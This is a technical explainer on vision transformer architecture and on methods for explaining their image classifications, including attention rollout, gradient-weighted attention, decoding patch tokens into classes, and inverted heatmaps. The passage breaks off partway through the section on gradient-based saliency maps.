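# Input attribution and neuron-role analysis for explaining vision transformers' image classifications

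## How a vision transformer classifies an image and what explaining it means

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence, using the transformer architecture first built for text. To classify an image, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. Two families of methods are meant to explain such a prediction after the network has made it. Input attribution gives each pixel or patch a number for its contribution to a chosen output, and these numbers can be drawn over the image as a heatmap. Neuron-role analysis examines what individual hidden units respond to and how they change the prediction. Both families depend on particular features of the architecture, and many of their methods must be modified when those features change.

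### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted a standard text transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Their base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Suppose its input is a color photograph of a pelican on a lake, 224 pixels on each side. The model cuts the photograph into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A learned matrix $E$ maps these numbers linearly to a vector of width $D$, which also happens to be 768 in the base model. The vector that represents a patch at a given layer is its patch token.

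In front of the 196 patch tokens the model places a class token, an extra learned vector that starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches on the way through. It then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x_1E;\; x_2E;\; \dots;\; x_{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

Without the position vectors, shuffling the patches would leave the prediction unchanged. Before training, these vectors hold no information about the layout of the grid, so the model has to learn from data that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that, after training, patches close together have similar position vectors, and rows and columns show up in the pattern of similarities.

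### Attention, layer normalization and the MLP

Each of the 12 layers makes two updates to the tokens. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes every token separately:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention and LN for layer normalization. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads per layer, each working in $D_h = 64$ dimensions. With $x$ as the normalized tokens, one head computes

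$$q = xW_Q,\quad k = xW_K,\quad v = xW_V,\qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{head}(x) = Av$$

The letters stand for queries, keys and values. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights form $A$, a 197 by 197 table whose class-token row gives the share of each token's value vector in what the class token receives. The layer then joins the head outputs and multiplies them by an output matrix $W_O$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of small language models, pointed out that this is the same as giving every head its own block of $W_O$ and adding up the results, so the heads are independent and additive. Within each head, $A$ determines which tokens the head draws on, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it passes along. A weight of 0.3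 on a patch of water could therefore raise the pelican logit, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the head passes along.

Layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as a way to stabilize and speed up training, rescales a vector by its own mean and spread. In a transformer it acts on the 768 entries of one token at a time. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the usual form:

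$$\text{LN}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the token's entries, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, changing one ingredient rescales all the others.

The MLP widens each token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies an activation function called GELU, which lets large positive values through almost unchanged and flattens negative ones towards zero, and projects the result back to 768:

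$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{GELU}(xW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i\, o_i + b_{\text{out}}, \qquad a_i = \text{GELU}(x \cdot r_i + b_i)$$

The vector $r_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$, and $o_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. A neuron is one term of this sum, and its activation is $a_i$. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) also places the neuron after the first linear layer. Each $o_i$ does not change after training, so when the pelican photograph replaces a photograph of a truck, only the activations change, and the MLP's output is a new weighted sum of the same 3,072 output vectors plus a constant. ViT-B/16 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, and each has a separate activation at each of the 197 tokens.

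Every neuron analysis rests on this rewriting, which is exact, but the usual interpretation goes beyond the formula. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) described the layer in language models as a memory in which $r_i$ is a key that matches a pattern and $o_i$ is the value that the match retrieves. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still uses the same sum to study arithmetic in language models. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the idea to ViTs in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. Many language models use one word list, and often one matrix, for both input and output, so researchers can translate both keys and values into words. A ViT takes in patches and outputs classes, so Vilas and colleagues compared only the values with classes and left the meaning of the keys open. The formula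 also doesn't guarantee that a neuron matches one recognizable pattern, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

### From the residual stream to the logits

Both updates in a layer add something to what is already there. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream: every attention block and MLP reads from it and adds its own output to it. For the class token, the stream after the last layer is simply

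$$z_{12}^{\text{cls}} = z_0^{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \text{MSA}_\ell^{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{12} \text{MLP}_\ell^{\text{cls}}$$

The network's head normalizes this vector and takes its dot product with a learned weight vector $w_c$ for each class, which gives one logit per class. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the standard image-classification dataset, has 1,000 classes. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

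Putting the two sums together gives the direct contribution of a single neuron to a single class. The mean $\mu$ is itself a linear function of the vector, so if one holds only the final $\sigma$ at the value it took for the image, normalization becomes linear apart from the constant $\beta$, and a neuron with activation $a_i$ at the class token adds

$$\frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\;(\gamma \odot w_c)\cdot(o_i - \bar{o}_i)$$

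to the logit of class $c$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\bar{o}_i$ is the mean of the entries of $o_i$. The same neuron has no direct contribution at a patch token. What it writes there can reach the logits only if a later attention head carries it to the class token, and in layer 12 no later head exists, so the last MLP could output anything at all on the patch tokens without changing the prediction.

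There are too many of these indirect routes to trace by hand, so many methods summarize them with a gradient. The gradient of the pelican logit with respect to a pixel or an activation is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes very slightly and the other numbers that feed into the calculation stay fixed.

### Classifying with text: CLIP

Much of the work on ViT internals uses a model without a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which pairs an image encoder, often a ViT, with a text encoder. Its training data were 400 million images with accompanying text. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training raises the similarity between an image's vector and the vector of its own text and lowers the similarity to all the other texts. To classify the pelican photograph, one encodes a sentence such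 as "An image of a pelican" for each candidate class and compares:

$$\text{logit}_c = e^{t}\,\frac{I \cdot T_c}{\lVert I\rVert\,\lVert T_c\rVert}$$

$I$ is the image vector, $T_c$ is the text vector for class $c$, and $e^t$ is a learned scale. The text encoder in effect generates the weights of a linear classifier for any given set of classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labeled training images.

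Text vectors take the place of $w_c$, so the sum over layers still applies, and each term can be compared with any phrase. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the image vector into contributions from layers, heads and patch tokens. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs with their averages over a dataset, a form of ablation, reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 70.2% to 67.0% in a base-size model and by less in two larger ones. Doing the same to all attention layers except the last four also reduced accuracy only slightly. The MLPs may still matter through their effect on later layers, because the experiment left that effect unchanged and measured only their direct contributions.

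### Swin and linear attention

In a plain ViT every token can attend to every other, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by computing attention only within square windows. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so a 224-pixel image gives 56 × 56 = 3,136 tokens. At that stage, global attention would need about 9.8 million pairwise scores per head, while windows of 7 by 7 tokens need about 154,000. The windows shift by three tokens from one layer to the next, which lets information cross their borders. This shifting raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.2% to 81.3% in the smallest model. Between stages the network merges each group of 2 by 2 neighboring tokens, until a 7 by 7 grid remains. Swin has no class token and instead applies a linear classifier to the average of the final 49 tokens.

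Linear attention keeps the global reach and changes the formula. In EfficientViT, Cai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *EfficientViT*, replaced the exponential inside the softmax with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero:

$$O_i = \frac{\text{ReLU}(Q_i)\left(\sum_j \text{ReLU}(K_j)^\top V_j\right)}{\text{ReLU}(Q_i)\left(\sum_j \text{ReLU}(K_j)^\top\right)}$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. The network computes the two sums over $j$ once and reuses them for every token $i$, so it never forms the table $A$, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens. This formula cannot concentrate the implied attention sharply on a few tokens. Cai and colleagues added convolutions, small filters that slide over the grid, to recover local detail. *HSMLA* (2026) builds on the same formula but first applies filters of three sizes to the queries, keys and values.

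### Location, dependence and mechanism

Suppose ViT-B/16 gives "pelican" the highest logit for the photograph. Input attribution is meant to identify which patches this output depended on. Neuron-role analysis concerns which internal units carried the evidence from those patches to the logit. Explanations of both kinds often shift between claims about where the pelican is, what the output depends on, and how the model computes that output.

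Localization measures how much of a heatmap falls on an object that a person has marked in the photograph, such as the pelican. The person can mark it without running the model, so the mark doesn't show what the model relied on. If the model relied on the water, a heatmap that neatly covers the bird is a wrong explanation, even if it looks convincing.

Which parts of an image affect the output is a fact about the model, and we can test it by changing the input and checking whether the logit changes. The test needs a baseline, a reference that stands for "absent". Painting the lake gray and replacing it with a meadow are different comparisons, and the water may affect the logit in one but hardly at all in the other. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually changes the output.

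There is good reason to expect a vision transformer's prediction to depend on parts of the image outside the labeled object. Vilas and colleagues compared the last-layer patch tokens of a ViT with 32-pixel patches to the class weights. The correct class ranked first for 72% of the tokens on the labeled object and 56% of those outside it. When they removed the object's patches from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 39% of the remaining tokens. Part of that may come from the outline left by the missing patches, and the figures concern patch tokens rather than the final prediction, but the surroundings evidently carry a good deal of class information. Gandelsman and colleagues tested the prediction more directly with Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs water birds and land birds with matching or mismatched backgrounds. They removed the contributions of CLIP attention heads that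 they had linked to the misleading background cue, and accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy rose from 48% to 73%.

A claim about mechanism goes further than either. Two networks could produce identical heatmaps by depending on the same patches of bill and water, even if one relied on a handful of neurons tuned to bills and the other on hundreds of weak contributions. Gandelsman and colleagues add that a heatmap cannot show the effect of attributes such as size or shape, which have no location of their own in the image. Wang and colleagues conclude that input explanations cannot reveal a model's internal mechanism. That seems right, although a list of influential neurons does not reveal it either without evidence of what the neurons respond to and how they affect one another.

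### Why methods for convolutional networks need changes

Most attribution methods were first developed for convolutional networks, which represent an image using small sliding filters. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to highlight the pixels that mattered for a class. Raw gradients are available in any of these models, but other methods make further assumptions. The widely used Grad-CAM weights the network's last grid of features by their gradients. It assumes that each cell still represents its own region of the image and feeds into the logit through an average over the grid.

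In a ViT with a class token, neither part of the assumption can be relied on. Attention mixes information across the whole image long before the last layer, and the head reads only the class token, so the gradient at the final patch tokens is zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that their rankings change with the architecture. For ViT-B/16, it had to apply Grad-CAM at the input to the last layer rather than at its output.

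Some methods designed for the plain ViT do not carry over directly to other vision transformers. Two of the 13 methods use attention matrices, and Nishankar and colleagues could apply them to only one of their seven transformers, ViT-B/16. The other six have no class token, and the published rules do not cover their forms of attention. The output of a plain ViT is also easy to split into contributions from heads and patch tokens, but *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) notes that this split does not apply directly to models that compute attention within windows or grids.

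## Heatmaps from attention weights and decoded patch tokens

A plain ViT computes attention weights for every image it classifies, and the class token's row of each attention matrix holds one number per patch. Drawing that row over the image gives a heatmap with almost no extra computation. A second method, decoding, applies the classifier head to the patch tokens and draws each patch's score for a class. In their basic forms, both methods need only one run of the model and no gradients. But a patch's value in either heatmap can differ in size, and even in sign, from the patch's effect on the prediction.

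### Raw attention

In the last layer of ViT-B/16, each of the 12 heads has a class-token row of 197 weights. A head's raw attention map leaves out the weight that the class token gives itself and arranges the other 196 in a 14 by 14 grid. Averaging the heads produces one map for the layer. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) drew such maps for ViTs trained without labels and found that they outlined objects well enough to serve as rough segmentations. ViTs trained on labels, which are the usual subject of classification explanations, showed this less clearly. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that many researchers still use last-layer attention to estimate which patches matter, because it is simple.

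A last-layer weight is a weak measure of its patch's importance because it belongs to a patch token, not to the patch itself. By layer 12, eleven earlier rounds of attention have mixed content from all over the image into that token. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well attention weights track the importance of input words in a small six-layer text model, trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the examples they showed, the weights above layer three were close to uniform.

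### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back to the input. For each layer $\ell$, one averages the attention matrices of all heads into a single matrix $\bar A_\ell$. Attention adds its output to a token that is already there, so the method also has to represent what the token keeps. It does this by mixing the matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies across the layers:

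$$\hat A_\ell = 0.5\,\bar A_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots \hat A_1$$

The class-token row of $R$ is the heatmap. Some papers, such as *GMAR* (2025), use $\bar A_\ell + I$ without halving it. In a 12-layer model, this multiplies every score by $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ but leaves the pattern unchanged.

Suppose a network has two layers, a class token and only two patches, A and B. After the mixing step, the rows for the class token, A and B in layer 1 are

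$$\hat A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1\\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3\\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the class-token row in layer 2 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Rollout uses the layer-2 row to weight the three layer-1 rows:

$$0.6\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1) + 0.3\,(0,\,0.7,\,0.3) + 0.1\,(0,\,0.1,\,0.9) = (0.36,\; 0.40,\; 0.24)$$

Patch A therefore scores 0.40 and patch B 0.24. In layer 2 alone, A had three times the weight of B. The ratio is smaller in the rollout scores because 0.3 of token A's content came from patch B in layer 1, and rollout counts that share toward B. B's 0.24 is the sum of three routes: 0.06 that the class token received in layer 1 and kept, 0.09 that went through token A, and 0.09 that stayed in token B until layer 2.

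On the verb task, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain did not carry over to a larger pretrained language model that Abnar and Zuidema tested on sentiment, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither was very useful. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input to the output. Its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, and 197⁴ is about 1.5 billion.

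*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* used attention to choose which image patches to send to a classifier. Full rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across all layers, gave lower accuracy than last-layer attention unless very few patches were sent. The paper's alternative multiplies the matrices over only a chosen range of layers.

### What attention weights leave out

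Rollout would be exact, up to scale, in a network whose heads copied tokens unchanged and which had no MLPs or layer normalization, but no trained ViT meets these conditions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout to describe propagation through the attention weights, and explicitly not to describe how the hidden states evolve.

The most obvious omission from attention-weight heatmaps is the value vectors. If $f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)W_O$, the vector that a head passes on from a token, is close to zero, even a large attention weight $\alpha$ adds almost nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found that this happens systematically in BERT, a language model. Earlier studies had found very large attention weights on the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the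 length of $\alpha f(x)$ on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that these tokens contributed little. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for separators, so the two largely canceled, and −0.06 for ordinary words. ViTs have no separators, but in some of them a few background tokens with very large vectors spoil the attention maps.

*Token Transformation Matters* (2024) applies a related correction to ViTs. It measures how much the model changes each token's length and direction, and combines these measurements with the attention weights across all layers. Both measurements compare a token with its own earlier state, so by themselves they do not show whether the token counts for or against a class.

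The example above shows why that sign matters. Undoing the half-and-half mixing gives a raw class-token row of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in layer 2. Suppose the layer has one head, and that a full unit of attention on token A would lower the pelican logit by 1, while a full unit on token B would raise it by 4. Token A then contributes 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6, and token B contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Both the raw map and the rollout map still rank A first, even though it lowers the pelican logit.

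In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) objected that rollout adds up contributions that should cancel. They also pointed out that its result is the same for every class, because no class appears in the formula. If a sailing boat shares the lake with the pelican, rollout returns the same map for "pelican" and "sailboat". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout because the method stays close to the model's own routing of information, while acknowledging that it does not distinguish between classes.

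Averaging the heads also loses information, because a head that spreads its attention evenly dilutes one that concentrates on a few patches. *There is More to Attention* (2025) therefore rolls out each head separately, keeps only weights well above that head's mean, and gives more influence to heads with a high peak. The resulting heatmaps are cleaner but still show only attention weights, and the paper's class-specific version needs gradients.

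### Weighting attention by the class gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, gave a simple repair. One chooses a class $t$, takes its output $y_t$, and computes the gradient of $y_t$ with respect to every attention weight. In each layer, one multiplies the weights by their gradients entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads:

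$$\bar A = \text{mean}_h\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}\right]$$

A relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity. Going from the first layer to the last, one updates it by

$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

and finally reads the class-token row. The identity at the start and the addition at each step take the place of rollout's half-and-half mixing.

The gradient brings in much of what rollout leaves out. A head's output at token $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so the gradient with respect to one weight is

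$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $y_t$ with respect to that head's output. The value vector $v_j$ appears explicitly, and $g_i$ depends on the output matrix, all later layers with their MLPs, and the weights of class $t$. Multiplying by $A_{ij}$ then estimates how much the output would fall if that weight were zero and the others stayed the same.

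In the two-patch example, the layer-2 gradients for "pelican" are −1 for A and 4 for B. Let the gradient for the class token itself be zero. The products are −0.6 and 0.8, and after clipping only the 0.8 for B remains. Suppose that in layer 1 the clipped products for token B's row are 0.1 for patch A and 0.4 for patch B, and that the class token's row is zero. After layer 1, row B of $R$ is (0, 0.1, 1.4). The final class-token row is then

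$$(1,\,0,\,0) + 0.8\,(0,\,0.1,\,1.4) = (1,\; 0.08,\; 1.12)$$

The map omits the class token's own entry. Patch B now scores 1.12 and patch A scores 0.08, reversing their order under rollout. A different class would produce different gradients and therefore a different map.

Clipping removes patch A's negative contribution, so a reader of the map cannot tell a patch that counts against the pelican from one that is irrelevant. The scores also do not add up to the logit, so the method lacks completeness. Each gradient is accurate only for small changes, but readers may use the map to draw conclusions about removing whole patches. In Chefer and colleagues' tests on ViT-Base, the method outperformed rollout, though not by a wide margin. *GMAR* keeps the form of rollout and uses gradients only to weight the heads.

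### Decoding patch tokens into classes

All these maps score the movement of information between tokens. Decoding examines the content of the tokens. Since every token in every layer has the same width, nothing prevents one from applying the classifier head, with its class weights $w_c$, to patch token $j$ after layer $\ell$:

$$S_c(j,\ell) = w_c \cdot \text{LN}(z_{\ell,j})$$

up to a constant for each class. Drawn over the grid for $c$ = "pelican", these scores form a heatmap. Interpretability researchers call the equivalent operation on language models the logit lens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies it to the class token at intermediate layers, to find the layer at which the correct class first becomes the prediction. Training fits the head to the class token, so this use is fairly conservative. Training never fits the head to individual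 patch tokens, and whether it gives meaningful results there is an empirical question.

Vilas and colleagues found that decoded patch tokens often rank the correct class first. They scored each token by the rank of the correct class among all classes, scaled so that 1 means first place. In the last layer, 61% of patch tokens scored 1 in ViT-B/32, which has 32-pixel patches, and 67% did in ViT-B/16. The average score rose from layer to layer in all seven models they tested, and tokens on the object reached high scores earlier than tokens outside it. In ViT-B/32, 96% of images had at least one patch token that ranked the correct class first, although the model classified only 82% correctly. Vilas and colleagues infer that even misclassified images retain information about the right class. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the patch tokens, since each image has 49 of them and only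 one prediction.

In a further experiment on ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set all attention between different patch tokens to zero. The share of tokens for which the correct class ranked first fell from 61% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. Cutting the patch tokens off from the class token instead made no difference. The intervention takes the model far from its normal operation, but the result is still evidence against reading the heatmap literally. A patch token that decodes as "pelican" probably combines information from many patches, so its score is poor evidence about the content of its own 32 by 32 pixels.

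Vilas and colleagues also combined decoding with gradients. They decoded the class token after a given layer, computed the loss for a chosen class, and took the gradient with respect to the attention that the class token gave to each patch in that layer. They set the sign so that a high score means more attention to the patch would bring the class token closer to the class. Unlike Chefer and colleagues, they did not multiply by the attention weight, so a patch can score high even if the head gives it almost no attention. Comparing the map with the actual attention can therefore reveal patches that support the class but received little attention. For a photograph of an impala that ViT-B/32 labeled an ibex, they drew a separate map for each of the two classes. Summing the scores over layers and heads gives a single map for the image, which did about as well in patch-removal tests as the 2020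 method of Chefer and colleagues.

### MLP output vectors read as classes

Decoding also works on weights, since an MLP neuron's output vector $o_i$ has the same width as $w_c$. Vilas and colleagues scaled both vectors to unit length and took their dot product to measure how closely each neuron's output aligns with each class. They recorded the best match for every class in each layer. In the deeper layers, these matches were significantly closer than in a network with random weights, and the closest came from MLPs, not attention.

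Many of the output vectors group related classes. In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, one vector points most strongly towards racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball, and another towards three kinds of spider, harvestman and spider web. Other vectors mix in less related classes, such as one in ViT-B/16 whose top classes are guinea pig, beaver, hare and hamster, followed by catamaran. These examples come from manual inspection of layers with high scores, so they show that such neurons exist but not how common they are.

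To find out whether the model uses these vectors, Vilas and colleagues took the five most active neurons at each token and checked whether the correct class was among the five best matches for any of their output vectors. This happened most often in the second-to-last MLP layers, where it was significantly more common for images that the model classified correctly. In those layers, the class that best matched the whole MLP output was also the best match for one of the five most active neurons in 50% to 70% of cases. In the other cases, that class emerged from a combination of many neurons. One model, which classifies from the average of its patch tokens, did not follow most of these patterns. Vilas and colleagues suspect that it spreads class information over many output vectors. The evidence is correlational because it links active neurons to correct answers without switching any neuron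 off.

### Aligned and inverted maps

Vilas and colleagues compared classes within one token. A decoding heatmap makes a different comparison, between tokens for one class, and viewers usually expect the object to score highest. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of pretrained models. For each image they averaged the decoded score of the true class over the patch tokens on the object, $S_{\text{obj}}$, and over all other patch tokens, $S_{\text{bg}}$. A token counted as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lay inside a hand-drawn mask. Their summary measure is the share of images in which the object wins:

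$$\mathcal A = \frac{\text{number of images with } S_{\text{obj}} > S_{\text{bg}}}{\text{number of images}}$$

Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if $\mathcal A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. The cutoffs divide the range into equal thirds, and $\mathcal A$ ignores how large the difference is. For CLIP models, the score is the similarity between a patch token and the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. They usually decoded the second-to-last layer, because in most of these models the training loss does not depend on the last layer's patch tokens.

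Some of their results on PartImageNet++, a set of images with annotated objects, are as follows.

| Model | Object outscores background (% of images) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-S/16, trained on ImageNet-1k only | 98.4 | 89.7 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 | – |
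| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |

DeiT is a family of ViTs with its own training recipe, DINOv2 is a self-supervised model with a classifier added later, and sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose close neighbors also have low loss. The most informative comparison is between ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16, which have the same size and patch grid, were trained on the same labeled dataset and are about equally accurate, yet have nearly opposite decoded maps. In DeiT-S/16, the average score of the true class was −4.7 on the object and −0.6 on the background. All the CLIP-style models had inverted maps, including one that Schaffer and colleagues trained with a different loss to test whether the usual contrastive loss caused the inversion.

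They also ruled out some simpler explanations. A token with a longer vector gets a more extreme score, so they repeated the measurement on the inverted classifiers using only the angle between the token and the class weights. This changed DeiT-S/16's result from 1.4% to 1.3%. Decoding the last layer instead of the second-to-last moved CLIP-B/16 from 2.0% to 14.3% and ViT-B/16 from 98.4% to 93.8%, but no model changed category.

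These findings do not contradict those of Vilas and colleagues, who worked mainly with the kinds of ViT that turn out to be aligned, but they show that those results do not generalize to all vision transformers. $\mathcal A$ measures localization, so a value of 98.4% for ViT-B/16 is not evidence that the model relied on the object.

### Equally good weights, opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues used synthetic images in which only the object carried information about the class. An inverted map could therefore not be defended on the grounds that the background was informative, as water is for a pelican. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise unrelated to the class, with an 8 by 8 object placed at a random position. They trained 198 small classifiers with 12 layers each, and varied the ratio between the spread of pixel values in the object and in the background.

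When the background varied much more than the object, the classifiers tended to become aligned. With a faint background they tended to become inverted, and when the two were similar most showed no clear preference. CLIP-style models instead tended towards inversion at both extremes and alignment in the middle. These were only tendencies, and in one CLIP-style configuration, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, including the inverted ones.

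Schaffer and colleagues then proved that an inverted model can be optimal. Their proof uses an "image" of $N$ numbers. One number, at a random position, comes from a bell curve that depends on the class, and the others come from a background curve. For class $i$, each position $n$ has an evidence value $e_{i,n}$, proportional to how many times more probable its number is under the class than under the background. The optimal classifier adds up the evidence over all positions, $v_i = \sum_n e_{i,n}$, and uses $\log v_i + \beta_i$ as the logit, where $\beta_i$ is a constant for the class.

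A transformer with a single attention layer can compute this exactly. Each patch token begins with its evidence $e_{i,n}$ in a channel for class $i$, while the class token begins with zero there. Attention is uniform, and the value matrix multiplies everything by a constant proportional to a number $\alpha$. After attention, and with the residual stream added, the channel holds

$$\text{class token: } \alpha v_i, \qquad \text{patch token } n\text{: } e_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$$

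The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$:

$$\text{class token: } \log v_i + \beta_i, \qquad \text{patch token } n\text{: } \log\!\left(v_i + \frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right) + \beta_i$$

The heatmap still depends on $\alpha$, although the prediction does not. Suppose three patches have evidence 8, 1 and 1 for the true class, and the patch with 8 contains the object, so $v_i = 10$. With $\alpha = 1$, the decoded scores, leaving out $\beta_i$, are log 18 for the object and log 11 for the background. With $\alpha = -1$, they are log 2 and log 9. The logit is log 10 in both cases. In general, any positive $\alpha$ gives an aligned map on average, any $\alpha$ of −1 or below gives an inverted one, and a very large positive or negative $\alpha$ makes the map flat. Any loss computed from the logits is therefore the same for all these maps.

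The toy model is far simpler than a ViT, with one attention layer, uniform attention and a logarithm in the head. Schaffer and colleagues show that a linear head without the logarithm makes the same decisions and allows the same three outcomes, although its probabilities are no longer exact. The theorem shows that opposite maps are possible at the optimum, but not which one a given training run will produce. Nobody has explained why DeiT-S/16's maps are inverted and ViT-S/16's are not.

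The mechanism in the proof does point to a general gap in decoding, which applies $w_c$ directly to a patch token and skips the value and output matrices of the later attention heads that carry evidence from that token to the class token. If those matrices reverse a direction, a patch that decodes as strongly "not pelican" may raise the pelican logit. The decomposition of CLIP by Gandelsman and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies these matrices before scoring what each patch passes to the class token. The class labels that Vilas and colleagues attached to MLP output vectors have the same problem when a neuron writes to a patch token, but not when it writes to the class token.

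Reversing the values of an inverted map is not a safe fix either. When Schaffer and colleagues split the images for DINOv2-L/14 by class, the maps for animals were inverted in the second-to-last layer, while those for other objects showed no clear pattern. In the last layer, the maps for animals showed no clear pattern and those for other objects were aligned. Decoded patch tokens therefore have to be checked against annotated images for the particular model, layer and kind of object before anyone relies on them.

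## Heatmaps from gradients

The gradient of a class logit with respect to a pixel accounts for every path from that pixel to the prediction, including paths through the later attention heads that decoding skips. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all 150,528 color values of a 224×224 image. On a plain ViT, however, several gradient heatmaps locate the object barely better than chance. This is partly because of how gradients pass through attention and layer normalization, and simple changes to the backward pass can correct much of the problem.

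### Gradients at the pixels

The simplest map, called saliency, takes the absolute value of each gradient:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $x_i$ is one color value of one pixel. A high score means the logit is sensitive to tiny changes in $x_i$, in one direction or the other. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that this local sensitivity need not match what the pixel contributed.

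Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $x_i\,\partial y_c/\partial x_i$, which comes closer to measuring the pixel's contribution than the gradient alone. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the result is $w_i x_i$, the pixel's term in the sum. In a nonlinear network, the result is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at the actual image would stay the same as the pixel's value went to zero.

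Pixel gradients in deep networks also fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\epsilon_n$ to $N$ copies of the image and averages their gradients, which keeps what the copies have in common:

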